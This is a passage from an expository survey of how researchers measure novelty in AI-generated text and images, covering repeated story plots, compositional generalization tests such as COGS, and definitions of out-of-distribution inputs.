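The team applied this to 90 texts by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and to ten by people. Some prompts came in near-identical pairs. In one pair, the first prompt asked for a story in which the head of NASA explains to the incoming president why it is a secret that the Earth is flat, and in the second the secret was that the Earth is the center of the solar system. In both of Gemini's stories, a leader learns the secret, hears why the public must not know and reflects on the burden. GPT-4o's story for the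 first prompt has the same structure. A person who answered that prompt wrote a series of recollections instead, so the prompt did not dictate the structure.

The numbers show the same pattern but are small. Texts by two different models shared an average of 0.8 to 1.2 runs of two consecutive matching segments, compared with 0.3 to 0.9 for a model's text and a person's. Claude's texts shared slightly more of these runs with human texts (0.9) than with Gemini's (0.8). For runs of three segments, the average was 0.27 for every pair of models and at most 0.10 for a model and a person. Since there were only about 15 pairs of texts for two models and ten for a model and a person, those averages amount to a total of four runs and at most one.

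The matching is also hard to verify. Six linguistics students matched segments by hand, and QUDsim scored an F1 of 0.38 against their judgments, where 1 is perfect agreement and both misses and false alarms lower the score. Counting shared words scored 0.30, and asking a smaller version of GPT-4o to rate the similarity scored 0.36. The students often disagreed with each other, too. The sentences that two of them picked as answers to the same question overlapped by only 45%.

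### The same plot again

In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the opening of a very short Kafka story, in which a man asks a policeman the way to the station. In Kafka's version the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. None of GPT-4's 100 continuations resembled that ending. In 50 of them the policeman told the man to take the second left, in 18 the second right, and 16 mentioned a bakery. These results don't suggest copying from Kafka, and each continuation might pass a test of surface novelty.

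To score such repetition, Xu and colleagues cut a story into segments and have a model continue it 20 times from each earlier point. GPT-4 then judges whether a continuation contains an event like the one in segment *i*. If *p*(*i*, *j*) is the share of continuations from point *j* that do, the segment's score is

> SG(*i*) = −Σ λ^*j* · log *p*(*i*, *j*) / Σ λ^*j*, summed over *j* = 1 … *i* − 1, with λ = 0.9

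An event that appears in half the continuations adds little to the score, and one that appears in few or none adds a lot. Continuations from earlier points in the story get more weight, because an event that a model produces from just the first lines is more predictable. In tests on 100 stories and plot summaries, segments written by people scored significantly higher than segments written by GPT-4 or LLaMA-3. LLaMA-3's plots were almost as predictable from GPT-4's continuations as from its own.

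However, the scores compare both human and model stories with continuations by models, so a high score for a human story means that a model would not have written it. If 100 people had finished the Kafka fragment, many of them might also have sent the man left.

Repetition across stories can be extreme when the prompt gives no direction. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) collected 20,000 stories from four small models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, using requests such as "Write a story". Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "keeper" and "lighthouse", and more than half had a lighthouse.

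The models did not pick this up from what was common in training. "Elias" occurs 2,428 times per million words in the generated stories but about four times per million in the fiction that OLMo 3 saw in pretraining. Even in its post-training stories the rate is 53 per million, and only 3,053 of those 78,958 stories contain any of the 11 words. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that post-training steers models towards harmless stories, because many of the others involve copyrighted characters or adult content, but they did not test this. A story about Elias can therefore be unusual in the training data and still be the most predictable thing the model could write.

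Longer and more specific prompts do not remove the pattern. For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had GPT-4o mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries. The stories contained national symbols, but in most of them a character lives in or returns to a small town and settles a minor conflict by reviving a tradition. The study used only one model and one prompt, and *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) reports preliminary findings that the same model writes markedly different fiction depending on prompts and workflow.

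In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) reconstructed a prompt from each of 10,272 human stories and gave it to five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash then answered 304 questions about every story, such as how often it jumps in time. The models' stories had no subplots in 79% of cases, compared with 57% for the human stories. A classifier that used only the narrative answers could tell human from model stories with an F1 of 0.93. Editing 278 Gemini stories to remove clichés and overwrought prose lowered its F1 only from 0.955 to 0.939.

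Russell and colleagues also measured how rare each story was by its distance from the 25 most similar stories in the collection. The average human story was at the 71st percentile of rarity and the average model story at the 49th. Models wrote five in six of the stories, though, so a model story had more stories of its own kind to resemble. The spread within each group is a fairer measure, and it was 22% larger for people. But each model group had only one author while the human group had many, and a single novelist's stories would presumably also resemble one another.

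*AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) reports the opposite, that AI-generated fiction is in general more diverse than human fiction. It relies on embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. Embeddings respond strongly to subject matter, so stories that share a plot can still look different if their topics differ. In Xu and colleagues' tests, embedding similarity correlated only moderately (0.50) with people's judgments of whether two plot segments match, compared with 0.85 for GPT-4's judgments. Prompting may also have helped, since the most varied of the targeted genres used complex prompts with individual biographies.

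### The problem of grain

All of these results depend on how much detail the matching rule ignores. Every story is old if two stories match whenever something happens in both, but almost every story is new if a match requires every sentence to have the same parse tree. Between these extremes, the same text can be new under one rule and old under another. For example, most of GPT-2's sentences have new parse trees, but almost all of the individual links in those trees are old.

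A classic coarse rule comes from the folklorist Vladimir Propp, who reduced about 100 Russian folktales to 31 plot functions, such as a prohibition, a villain's crime, a departure and a return. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Convergence or Imitation?*, describe *Cinderella* with six of them. Propp's functions keep a fixed order, so there are only 736,281 possible six-function plots. OLMo 3's pretraining data includes 33 million documents marked as literature, or about 45 for each of these plots. Real stories are not spread evenly across the plots, but under this rule a model could hardly write a new six-function plot. Ma and colleagues had to revise the list to 34 functions for Chinese web novels, adding memory loss among others, so the list depends on the stories one wants to describe.

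Researchers choose the level of abstraction by judgment. Namuduri and colleagues chose segments that would yield questions "neither too specific nor too abstract". Xu and colleagues told GPT-4 to disregard names, objects and dates, and they note that a different instruction would catch finer repetitions, such as the second left. A human baseline helps in interpreting a score at any given level, but researchers still have to choose the level. In RAVEN, GPT-2's text is less novel than human text in its dependency arcs and slightly more novel in its parse trees.

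### Is one level the right one?

One option is to treat cases as sharing a structure when success on some of them predicts success on the others. If someone who can form the plural of "cat" can form the plural of almost any noun, a new plural is not a new structure for that person. Tests such as COGS, which withholds certain grammatical combinations from training, rest on a similar idea. In McCoy and colleagues' data on words that GPT-2 coined, the model chose the right ending for 72 of 74 new plurals, so by this criterion "Brazilianisms" was a new word with a structure the model could already use reliably. But when GPT-2 made up acronyms and spelled them out, only 28% fitted their expansions, against 81% in human text, so it apparently could not rely on the rule "take the first letter of each word".

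This criterion is not arbitrary, because further cases can refute it. But the level it identifies depends on the learner and the skill, and it requires a clear definition of success, which exists for grammar but not for plot. Predicting something else about stories, such as who wrote them, does not show which level is right for plot. Russell and colleagues' classifier could predict authorship from narrative choices, but classifiers trained on the raw text did even better, with an F1 above 0.99.

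Another candidate is the level at which readers notice repetition. Xu and colleagues had four people rate how surprising each segment of nine LLaMA-3 stories was. The automatic score correlated with their average rating at 0.55, which was higher than any one rater's agreement with the other three (0.38 to 0.49). This suggests that, at least in those stories, readers respond to something close to the events with names and objects left out.

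The evidence for sentence patterns is much weaker. Tutone and colleagues found that readers rated stories with more repetitive sentence patterns, or denser syntactic templates, slightly lower for surprise and originality, but the correlations were not statistically significant. Their clearest result on templates was that readers found these stories more elaborate (0.29). Readers also rated model and human stories about equally novel, at 3.18 and 3.03 out of 5. But Tutone and colleagues measured templates within each story, while the sameness that Hamilton and Mimno describe appears only across stories. Someone who reads one story about Elias can't notice it, but a magazine editor who reads fifty will notice the repeated name.

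The level of detail at which readers notice new structure therefore depends on what they have read, while the level that predicts a model's success varies with the skill. Neither level is right for every purpose. A test of whether a model has learned English plurals should ignore which noun it used, but an editor choosing between two lighthouse stories needs a rule that distinguishes them.

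## Are unseen combinations still unseen after training on the web?

Finding out whether a structure is new to a model usually means searching its training text. Tests of compositional generalization avoid this search because the researcher writes the training set, deliberately leaves out some combinations, and tests the model on those. This works if the model learns only from that training set, but if it was first trained on much of the web, that text may already have included the missing combinations.

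### Withholding a combination on purpose

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) is a test in which a model reads an English sentence and writes its meaning in logical notation. For "A hedgehog ate the cake", the notation records an eating event, with a hedgehog as the eater and the cake as the thing eaten. The word "hedgehog" appears in only one training sentence, as the subject. The test then uses it as the object, in sentences such as "The baby liked the hedgehog". Many other nouns appear in both positions during training, so the model has seen "hedgehog" and has seen nouns used as objects, but has never seen "hedgehog" as an object.

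This is one of 21 cases. In another, a verb appears only in the active voice in training and only in the passive in the test. In a third, phrases like "on the plate" follow objects in training and subjects in the test. In two more, clauses or phrases are nested at most two deep in training and up to twelve deep in the test.

Kim and Linzen trained Transformers and LSTMs from scratch on about 24,000 examples. The networks got 96–99% of ordinary test sentences right, but only 16–35% of sentences with combinations withheld from training. They did worse on new arrangements of phrases than on familiar words in new positions.

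### How different are the combinations?

Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, proposed a measure of how demanding such a test is. They call the basic parts atoms and the ways of combining them compounds. Suppose a model trains on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" and is tested on "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" The two sets have the same atoms but different compounds. Keysers and colleagues want the compounds to differ as much as possible while the atoms stay as similar as possible, so that unfamiliar parts cannot explain a failure.

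Both comparisons use the Chernoff coefficient, which measures how much two distributions overlap. If *p*ₖ is the share of item *k* in the training set and *q*ₖ its share in the test set, then

> C_α = Σ *p*ₖ^α · *q*ₖ^(1−α), summed over all items *k*
>
> divergence = 1 − C_α

The coefficient is 1 when the two distributions are identical and 0 when they share no items. Keysers and colleagues set α to 0.5 for atoms, which treats the two sets alike, and allow an atom divergence of at most 0.02. They set α to 0.1 for compounds because they care more about whether a compound occurs in training than how often.

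A small example shows the effect. Take only the questions about directing, which come in two forms, "Who directed X?" and "Did Y direct X?". In the test set 10% have the first form and 90% the second, and in the training set the proportions are reversed. (Questions about producing can have the opposite proportions, which keeps both verbs and both forms equally common everywhere and does not change the result.) The coefficient is then

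> 0.9^0.1 × 0.1^0.9 + 0.1^0.1 × 0.9^0.9 ≈ 0.125 + 0.722 = 0.847

and the compound divergence is about 0.15. If the test set stays as it is and the training set changes, the divergence changes as follows.

| Share of "Did Y direct X?" among the training questions about directing | Compound divergence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.15 |
| 1% | 0.30 |
| One in a million | 0.65 |
| None | 0.87 |

One leaked case in a million removes a quarter of the divergence. Small leaks therefore matter a lot by this measure, and a web corpus is very large.

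Keysers and colleagues applied the measure to 239,357 questions, mostly about films, that a program had generated from a set of rules. Testing only on question patterns that never occur in training gave a compound divergence of just 0.005, since a new pattern can consist entirely of familiar compounds. When they used the measure to choose the training and test sets, the divergence reached about 0.7, the most they could achieve according to Google Research's *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, a shorter account of the work. The three architectures they tested were less accurate at higher divergence.

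The calculation requires a record of the rules behind every example. Web text has no such record, so nobody can compute the divergence between a pretraining corpus and a test this way.

### What the web has already shown the model

Psychologists have long relied on a similar assumption about children. A child who says "teached" has presumably never heard an adult say it, so she must have applied the rule for regular verbs. McCoy and colleagues checked whether the same inference holds for GPT-2. They took a list of English verbs with irregular past tenses and removed compounds such as "unbind", auxiliaries, archaic verbs and verbs whose regular form is a common word. For all 92 remaining verbs, the incorrect regular form appears in GPT-2's training text. GPT-2 did write sentences like "We builded a bath" under some sampling settings, but this is weak evidence that it was applying a rule.

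Invented words may not be new to a model either. McCoy and colleagues generated 1,339 three-letter nonsense words modeled on "wug", which psychologists use to test whether children can form the plural of an unfamiliar word. All of them occur in the training text because part of it lists every possible three-letter sequence, and 57% of them also occur in the plural. The OLMo-2 corpus is about 400 times the size of GPT-2's.

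A search can also confirm that a combination is new. McCoy and colleagues found eight cases in which GPT-2 added an ending or a prefix to a word that appeared in the prompt or in text it had already generated, but nowhere in its training text. For example, it turned "LHAW", the name of a weapon, into "LHAWs". They also found that the models used some nouns as direct objects that never appeared as direct objects in the training text, which is a natural example of the hedgehog case.

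COGS has no such safeguard when the model is pretrained. Its withheld words are ordinary English, and a web corpus surely contains sentences in which somebody sees, feeds or likes a hedgehog. Pretrained models score much higher on it than models trained from scratch. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, reached about 83% with T5, an open model from Google. The question is how much of that gain comes from having seen the withheld words in pretraining.

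### Replacing the hedgehog

In 2022 Kim and Linzen, now with Paul Smolensky, returned to COGS to test whether unseen combinations are still unseen after training on the web. They used a version of T5 trained on a trillion tokens of English web text, and replaced the withheld words in two ways.

The first was to use invented strings of letters, such as "bahufowu" or "dvalcxw". They varied in length, and some alternated consonants and vowels while others were random. A search of T5's pretraining corpus found none of them. T5 still processes each string as a series of familiar fragments.

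The second was to add new tokens to T5's vocabulary. Each token has its own embedding, which training adjusts, but pretraining had never adjusted those of the new tokens. The researchers tried three starting values for them: random numbers, the average of the existing embeddings with some noise, and leftover embeddings that T5 had never used.

They then trained T5 further on the altered COGS training set until it had perfectly learned the sentences containing the new items. Accuracy on the generalization set fell from 83% to between 64% and 69% with the invented strings, to 32% with new embeddings initialized randomly, and to 6% with the other two kinds. On the word-level cases, 97% of the answers contained one of the new tokens, so the model could produce them, but it usually put them in the wrong logical form.

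The team concluded that earlier work had overestimated how well pretrained models generalize. They compared the original test to asking a child for the plural of "slug", which the child might have memorized, instead of the made-up word "wug".

### Unfamiliar word or unfamiliar role?

Replacing "hedgehog" with "bahufowu" ensures that the model hasn't already seen the word as an object, but it also removes everything else the model knew about the word. To separate these effects, the researchers added a second test that puts the new words in new sentences but keeps the roles they had in training. If "bahufowu" was a subject in training, it is a subject here as well. An error on this test suggests a problem with the word itself, since its role is familiar.

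The fair comparison is with the generalization cases that put a single word in a new role, excluding those that require a new arrangement of phrases.

| What replaces "hedgehog" | Familiar role | New role |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the real word) | 97% | 96% |
| Invented strings | 70–78% | 74–80% |
| New embedding, random start | 79% | 37% |
| New embedding, average start | 38% | 7% |
| Leftover embedding | 40% | 7% |

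With all four kinds of invented string, T5 does no worse in the new role than in the familiar one. The whole loss therefore seems to come from the items being unfamiliar. If web sentences with hedgehogs as objects had raised the original score, removing their help should have hurt the new role more than the familiar one. It did not, so the experiment shows that familiarity with a word helps, but not that T5 had relied on seeing the exact combinations the test withheld.

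The result differs with new embeddings. With the random start, accuracy falls by 18 points in the familiar role and about 60 in the new role. If the two difficulties simply add up, unfamiliarity accounts for about a third of the loss in the new role, and the role itself accounts for the rest. With the other two starts, unfamiliarity accounts for about two thirds. These proportions are rough because the two tests contain different mixes of sentences, but some of the loss clearly appears only when the model has to use a known item in a new role.

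Exposure to the words does not explain all of the benefit of pretraining either. Orhan found that T5-style models pretrained only on non-English text, or only on computer code, also did better on COGS than models trained from scratch. The code control is imperfect because code contains many English words, but little code is likely to be about the subjects of COGS sentences, such as hedgehogs.

A model can still fail on a structure that appeared in its web training data. English text is full of subjects like "the cake on the table", which the COGS training set leaves out. Three of the 21 COGS test cases use new arrangements of this sort, and the published averages imply that T5 got only about 5% of them right, even with real words. T5 had seen such sentences on the web, but only the COGS training set could teach it to write their meanings in the notation COGS uses.

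### What a fair test has to contain

A model can also fail because its training data do not determine the answer. Geiger, Cases and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, argue that a test should be fair, meaning that the training data are enough to support the generalization it requires. They built artificial tests that provably met this condition and asked models to identify the logical relation between two sentences. Standard neural networks still failed, and only models designed for the task did well, though not perfectly.

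By this standard, some COGS cases are doubtful. If "on the plate" follows only objects in training, a learner could conclude that such phrases attach to any noun or only to objects, since both rules fit every training sentence. People pick the first because they know how languages work, or already know English. Similarly, a learner that sees clauses nested only two deep can't tell from those examples whether twelve is allowed. A learner can also over-apply a rule when forming words, as when GPT-2 wrote "752th".

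Pretraining on the web supplies some of the missing evidence, since web text contains modified subjects and deeply nested clauses. This makes the test fairer, but the structures are no longer new to the model. Removing the evidence would make them new again, but it would also make the test unfair again.

The hedgehog case does not have this problem, since the training set shows many nouns in both roles. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky confirmed this in a further experiment, in which they trained a small T5 on COGS from scratch, using the new embeddings. It got 87% of the word-level generalization cases right, so the task was learnable from the data. The fully pretrained version of the same model got 33%.

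The evidence that pretraining on more web text makes a model worse at combining parts is uneven. The researchers also pretrained small T5 models on increasing amounts of Wikipedia. Accuracy on the whole generalization set was 75% with no pretraining, 52% after 50 million tokens, 79% after 100 million and 72% after a billion. It was 28% for the full model, which was pretrained on a trillion tokens of a different corpus. The decline across all the models was not statistically significant by the usual standard (*p* = 0.07), and nobody knows whether the final drop came from the amount of text or the type.

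The three researchers leave open which version of the test is right. People in such experiments usually see made-up words with ordinary spelling, such as "gorp", and a model in everyday use also encounters new words as strings of letters. For comparing the model with people or predicting its everyday behavior, 64–69% is therefore the better estimate. But a model that had learned a general rule should apply it however an item is represented, and T5 did not. These results come from a model that is small by current standards.

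### Do other tests agree?

Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, repeated the replacement with invented strings on COGS and extended it to two other datasets. GeoQuery contains human-written geography questions paired with database queries. SCAN contains artificial commands, such as "turn left after jump twice", paired with action sequences. The pretrained models, T5 and Meta's BART, lost a lot of accuracy when invented strings replaced the original words, but the models trained from scratch did not. This supports the view that exposure to the words during pretraining had raised the pretrained models' scores.

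Sun and colleagues mainly studied whether different tests of compositional generalization rank models in the same order. They measured this with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two tests rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Across six kinds of model and 18 ways of splitting the data, the average τ was 0.22, which means that two tests ranked about nine of the 15 pairs of models in the same order. Repeating the same test with different random seeds gave a τ of 0.76. Replacing words also changed the ranking. The τ between the original COGS and its versions with invented strings was only about 0.6, and between the original and altered versions of one SCAN test it was less than 0.3.

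One SCAN test shows that prior exposure to a word does not by itself determine whether a model can use it in new combinations. The training set contains "jump" only as a single command, and the test contains longer commands with it, such as "jump twice". T5 and BART must both have read "jump" many times in pretraining, but T5 got 95% of the test commands right and BART got 0.4%, about the same as models trained from scratch. T5 got only 11% to 34% on the versions of SCAN built to maximize compound divergence, where the words are common but the test uses combinations of rules withheld from training.

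### Sorting the test by what the model has seen

Testers can also keep the items unchanged and check which ones appeared in the model's training data. Researchers have done this with CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption fits an image. A typical test gives CLIP an image, its correct caption and a second caption with the attributes swapped, such as "a red cube and a blue sphere" against "a blue cube and a red sphere". To choose correctly, the model has to link each attribute to the right object, which *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) calls binding. A model that registers only which words and things are present can't tell the captions apart.

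*CREPE* (2023) made separate test sets for models trained on three open collections of web images. Each set distinguished combinations that occur in the collection, combinations that do not, and combinations whose parts do not occur either. Most later tests made no such distinction. *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) reports that the four strongest CLIP variants averaged 56–58% across a range of tests, against 52% for the original CLIP. All four had trained further on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and several of the tests take their images from COCO or a similar collection, Visual Genome. The paper attributes the gain to the quality of the data and the training method, since larger collections did not help consistently. The variants may also have scored higher because they had already seen the tested combinations in training.

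Peng, Uselis and colleagues examined that possibility in *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest* (ICML 2026). They first built an artificial dataset in which they knew which bindings a model had seen. All nine versions of CLIP they tested were most accurate on items with only seen bindings, less accurate on items with some unseen bindings, and least accurate on items with only unseen bindings.

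They then checked which bindings in three existing tests also occur in COCO. In one test, ARO VG-A, the correct captions overlapped with COCO 79.8% of the time and the swapped captions 41.8%, as might be expected, since swapping attributes tends to produce things people rarely photograph. This difference provides a shortcut. A program that never looks at the image could check one binding from each caption against COCO, choose the caption whose binding it finds there, and flip a coin if it finds both or neither. It would choose correctly about 69% of the time (0.5 + (0.798 − 0.418)/2), compared with 50% for guessing. A model that prefers familiar phrases could therefore score well without binding attributes to objects.

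The shortcut disappears when all of an item's bindings occur in COCO or none do. When Peng and colleagues kept only those items, the models' ranking changed. Accuracy also fell from seen to unseen bindings in the two other tests, though with more noise.

The artificial dataset gives a firmer result than the comparison with COCO. COCO represents only the text and images of the further training. CLIP's original 400 million pairs are unpublished, so a binding missing from COCO may well have occurred in them. Only 1.2% of the ARO VG-A items share no binding with COCO, which leaves few cases for testing how the models handle unseen bindings.

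Models of this kind can avoid this failure. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) confirms that CLIP's binding does not carry over to unseen combinations, then trains similar models from scratch on artificial scenes with one or two objects. Each object combines values of several properties, so three properties with ten values each would give 1,000 possible objects. The models trained on between 10% and 90% of the possible objects and then had to recognize the rest. When they had seen few, they did little better than a model that ignores which property belongs to which object. As the share rose, accuracy on unseen objects approached 100%.

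Whether a model can handle a new combination may thus depend on what share of related combinations it has seen. The researchers could control this share in their artificial scenes, but nobody controls it in web data. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) points out that covering every combination of concepts would take a prohibitive number of training examples.

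## Where does the training distribution end?

The tests in the last section withheld particular combinations from a model. Researchers also claim more broadly that some inputs lie outside a model's training distribution. This is the probability distribution from which they assume the training data come, and an input is out-of-distribution if it is impossible or very unlikely under that distribution. Nobody can inspect the distribution directly, because a corpus is only a finite sample from it. Researchers therefore have to decide how far it extends beyond the sample, and they have drawn the boundary in several incompatible ways.

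### Zero probability and low probability

The strictest boundary is where the probability under the training distribution is zero. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the two standard definitions of shift for programs that label images. Semantic shift occurs when the test uses only categories that never occur in training, so P_train(*y*) = 0 for every test category *y*. Covariate shift occurs when the categories stay the same but the images look different. For a model trained on photographs of cats and dogs, a photograph of a horse is a semantic shift and a charcoal drawing of a cat is a covariate shift.

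The zero-probability test works when someone has listed all the training categories. Lin and colleagues argue that it fails for models trained on the web, where categories are open-ended and blend into one another. Most developers also keep their training data private, so outsiders cannot confirm that a category is missing.

For text, the test gives absurd answers whichever distribution we use. If the distribution is the corpus itself, every sentence not in the corpus has zero probability, so even a banal new sentence about the weather is out-of-distribution. If it is the distribution the model has learned, nothing is out-of-distribution, because a language model gives every token some probability at every step.

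Low probability is a poor test of whether a text lies outside the training distribution, because any long text is improbable. The Rusty-DAWG study assumed at least 1.8 bits of unpredictability for most tokens of ordinary prose. At that rate, a particular passage of 100 tokens has a probability of about 2⁻¹⁸⁰, or less than one in 10⁵⁴. Averaging the log-probability over the tokens removes the effect of length, but someone still has to choose a cutoff, and endless repetition of one phrase can count as more typical than a good paragraph.

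Images and other continuous data pose a further problem because their probability density depends on how one describes them. Suppose a collection contains pictures of squares with sides spread evenly between 0 and 10 centimetres. A 1 cm square and a 9 cm square have equal density when measured by side length. When the same squares are measured by area *A*, the density is 1/(20√*A*), which is nine times as high for the smaller square.

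### The convex hull

A geometric definition avoids probability. It treats every training example as a point whose coordinates are the numbers that describe it, such as the brightness of each pixel. The convex hull of the points is the region that a tight wrapping around them would enclose. A point *x* lies in it if it is a weighted average of the training points:

> *x* = λ₁*x*₁ + λ₂*x*₂ + … + λ_N *x*_N, with every λ ≥ 0 and the λs adding up to 1

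Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, define interpolation as the case where a new example lies in the convex hull of the dataset. Every other case is extrapolation. People often explain the success of neural networks by saying that they interpolate, and the paper attacks that explanation with a theorem that it credits to Bárány and Füredi (1988). If *N* points come uniformly at random from a ball in *d* dimensions, and a new point comes from the same ball, then as *d* grows

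> probability that the new point lies in the hull → 1 if *N* > 2^(*d*/2) / *d*, and → 0 if *N* < 2^(*d*/2) / *d*

For 100 dimensions the threshold is 2⁵⁰/100, or about 11 trillion points, though this is only a rough guide because the theorem describes a limit. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has about a million training images, each made up of 150,528 numbers.

That threshold is probably also far too low. *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (2020) reports a proof by Pivovarov that filling most of a ball takes roughly *d*^(*d*/2) random points, which is 10¹⁰⁰ for 100 dimensions. The smaller threshold seems to be the number of points needed before any of them falls inside the hull of the others, which happens long before the hull fills the ball. The correction strengthens the paper's argument.

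A blog post that reproduces the paper's results under the same title explains the effect by comparing volumes. A square with sides of length 1 covers a ninth of a square with sides of length 3, the corresponding cube fills a twenty-seventh of the larger one, and in 100 dimensions the share is about 2 in 10⁴⁸. A point is inside the hull only if it doesn't stick out in any direction, and each added dimension adds directions in which it can. For normally distributed data, a new point has an even chance of falling inside with about ten training points in two dimensions and about 250 in seven.

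Natural images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests, but that does not necessarily remove this problem. Balestriero and colleagues tested artificial data that lay along a single bending curve, so that one number fixed the position of each point. The number of examples needed still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions through which the curve bent. They also tested the representations inside a trained image network, using 10, 20 or 30 randomly chosen numbers out of 512. With 10 numbers, 90–95% of test images fell inside the hull of the training images, depending on the dataset. With 30, the share was 0–14%.

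By this definition, practically every new image counts as extrapolation, including ordinary test photographs that networks label correctly. Random static counts too, so the definition cannot show where familiar inputs end. Balestriero and colleagues similarly conclude that it is a poor indicator of how well a model will generalize.

### Does a learned space rescue interpolation?

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replies in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* that the hull should be measured in the right space. If two training points lie on an arc, a new point between them on the arc is off the straight line that joins them, so it is outside their hull. Anyone who knows about the arc would still say it lies between them.

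To find the underlying space, he examined the 128 numbers in the last layer before the decision in networks that recognize handwritten digits or small photographs. He trained an autoencoder, a second network that compresses those numbers into a smaller set and then rebuilds them. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to keep the original accuracy. In this smaller space, most test images lay inside the hull of the training images, and better networks needed fewer dimensions.

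Balestriero and colleagues had already given a reason to distrust such compression. They used eight popular methods to reduce the corners of a cube in eight or more dimensions to two dimensions. No corner of a cube lies in the convex hull of the others, but all eight methods lost the information about which points were inside and which were outside. Bonnasse-Gahot's accuracy check shows that his compression kept what the network needs to classify an image, but not that it preserved which points lie inside or outside the hull of the original data.

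Even if it did, the hull would still fail as a criterion, because it now contains nearly every test image, including those the network gets wrong. Bonnasse-Gahot found no obvious relationship between a network's accuracy and the share of test images in the hull. Nearness to training examples predicted success better, which fits François Chollet's view that such networks generalize locally. These results come from small networks and two simple image collections. Measuring distance also requires a space, and here that space came from the model being tested.

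### Hyperpolation

In *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord adds a third case to the usual two. He considers data that all lie on a line, a plane or some other flat slice of a larger space. Reaching a new point inside the hull of the data is interpolation, and reaching one outside the hull but still on the slice is extrapolation. Hyperpolation is reaching a point off the slice, in a direction in which the data do not vary.

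It may seem impossible to say anything about such a point. Ord's main example is a wavy curve that fits the first of these equations, which he extends to the second:

> *f*(*x*) = cos(√(*x*² + 400))
>
> *f*(*x*, *y*) = cos(√(*x*² + *y*²))

The second equation describes circular ripples on a pond, and the curve is a straight cut through them 20 units from the centre, since 400 is 20². The ripple equation is simpler than the curve's because it doesn't contain the unexplained number 400. But the curve could also continue unchanged in the new direction. At the point *x* = 0, *y* = 10, the unchanged curve gives a height of cos 20, or about 0.41, and the ripple gives cos 10, or about −0.84. Both surfaces fit all the data perfectly, so the only reason to prefer the ripple is that it is simpler.

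Ord admits that infinitely many surfaces fit, but notes that the same is true of interpolation and extrapolation. In an online discussion of Ord's paper, a reader objected that one can interpolate between any set of points, whereas the examples of hyperpolation are special cases in which the whole is simpler than the slice. Continuing the curve unchanged is the only method that always works, and it adds nothing. Ord allows that a best answer may exist only in the special cases. People can find such answers, though. He cites a psychology experiment by Lucas and colleagues (2012) whose participants generalized beyond the slice they had seen, in a way consistent with a preference for simple functions.

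Ord connects this to art and science. A story that mixes existing works is like interpolation, and a parody that exaggerates Oscar Wilde's style is like extrapolation. Works such as Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain* or Allen Ginsberg's *Howl* went in a direction that earlier works had not. He links this closely to Boden's transformational creativity, which she describes as changing, adding or removing dimensions of a conceptual space. For a generative model, the task is to find high-quality new items off the slice, where judging quality is hardest.

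He suggested that the models of 2024 lacked fundamental creativity because they hyperpolate poorly, and noted that they had apparently produced no new results in mathematics or science. Models have since produced such results, but a new result does not by itself refute him, because a proof may stay within established axioms, as the theorem prover's did in Bundy's objection to Boden.

The definition is also hard to apply to real data. The corner pixels of the digits in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals, are always blank, so a 7 with a speck in the corner is strictly a case of hyperpolation. But a million varied photographs almost certainly differ at least slightly in every direction, so no new picture could count as hyperpolation. Ord therefore suggests replacing the flat slice with a curved surface near which the data lie, as the positions of mobile phones lie near the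 surface of the Earth. This requires deciding where the surface is and how thick it can be.

One of his own examples shows that whether an output counts as new depends on what it is compared with. Some models turn a single photograph into a short video. Relative to the photograph, this is hyperpolation, since one frame contains no variation in time. But the models were trained on many videos, so their training data contains many examples of a frame followed by the next few seconds.

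### Pictures in a style the model has not seen

Vision allows better tests than these definitions suggest, because researchers can search some image collections and remove images from them. CLIP models trained on data like LAION-400M, an open collection of captioned images from the web, recognize objects in sketches and paintings far better than older networks trained only on photographs. Many people took this as evidence that CLIP generalizes to new styles.

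CLIP still did well after an earlier study removed close matches to the test images from its training data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, found that the remaining data still contained at least 11 million renditions, such as sketches, paintings and graphics. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions, and built two datasets, LAION-Natural with 57 million photographs and LAION-Rendition with 16 million renditions. They also removed misplaced images from the test sets. They then trained CLIP from scratch on equally large sets with and without renditions.

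| Training images (57 million) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

CLIP trained without renditions lost more than half of its accuracy on them but none on photographs. On most of the rendition tests, it was about 0.4 times as accurate as CLIP trained with renditions, and this ratio hardly changed as the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million images. The classifier for photographs was 98% precise on its validation data, so LAION-Natural may contain roughly a million images that aren't photographs, and the loss might be larger with a perfectly clean set.

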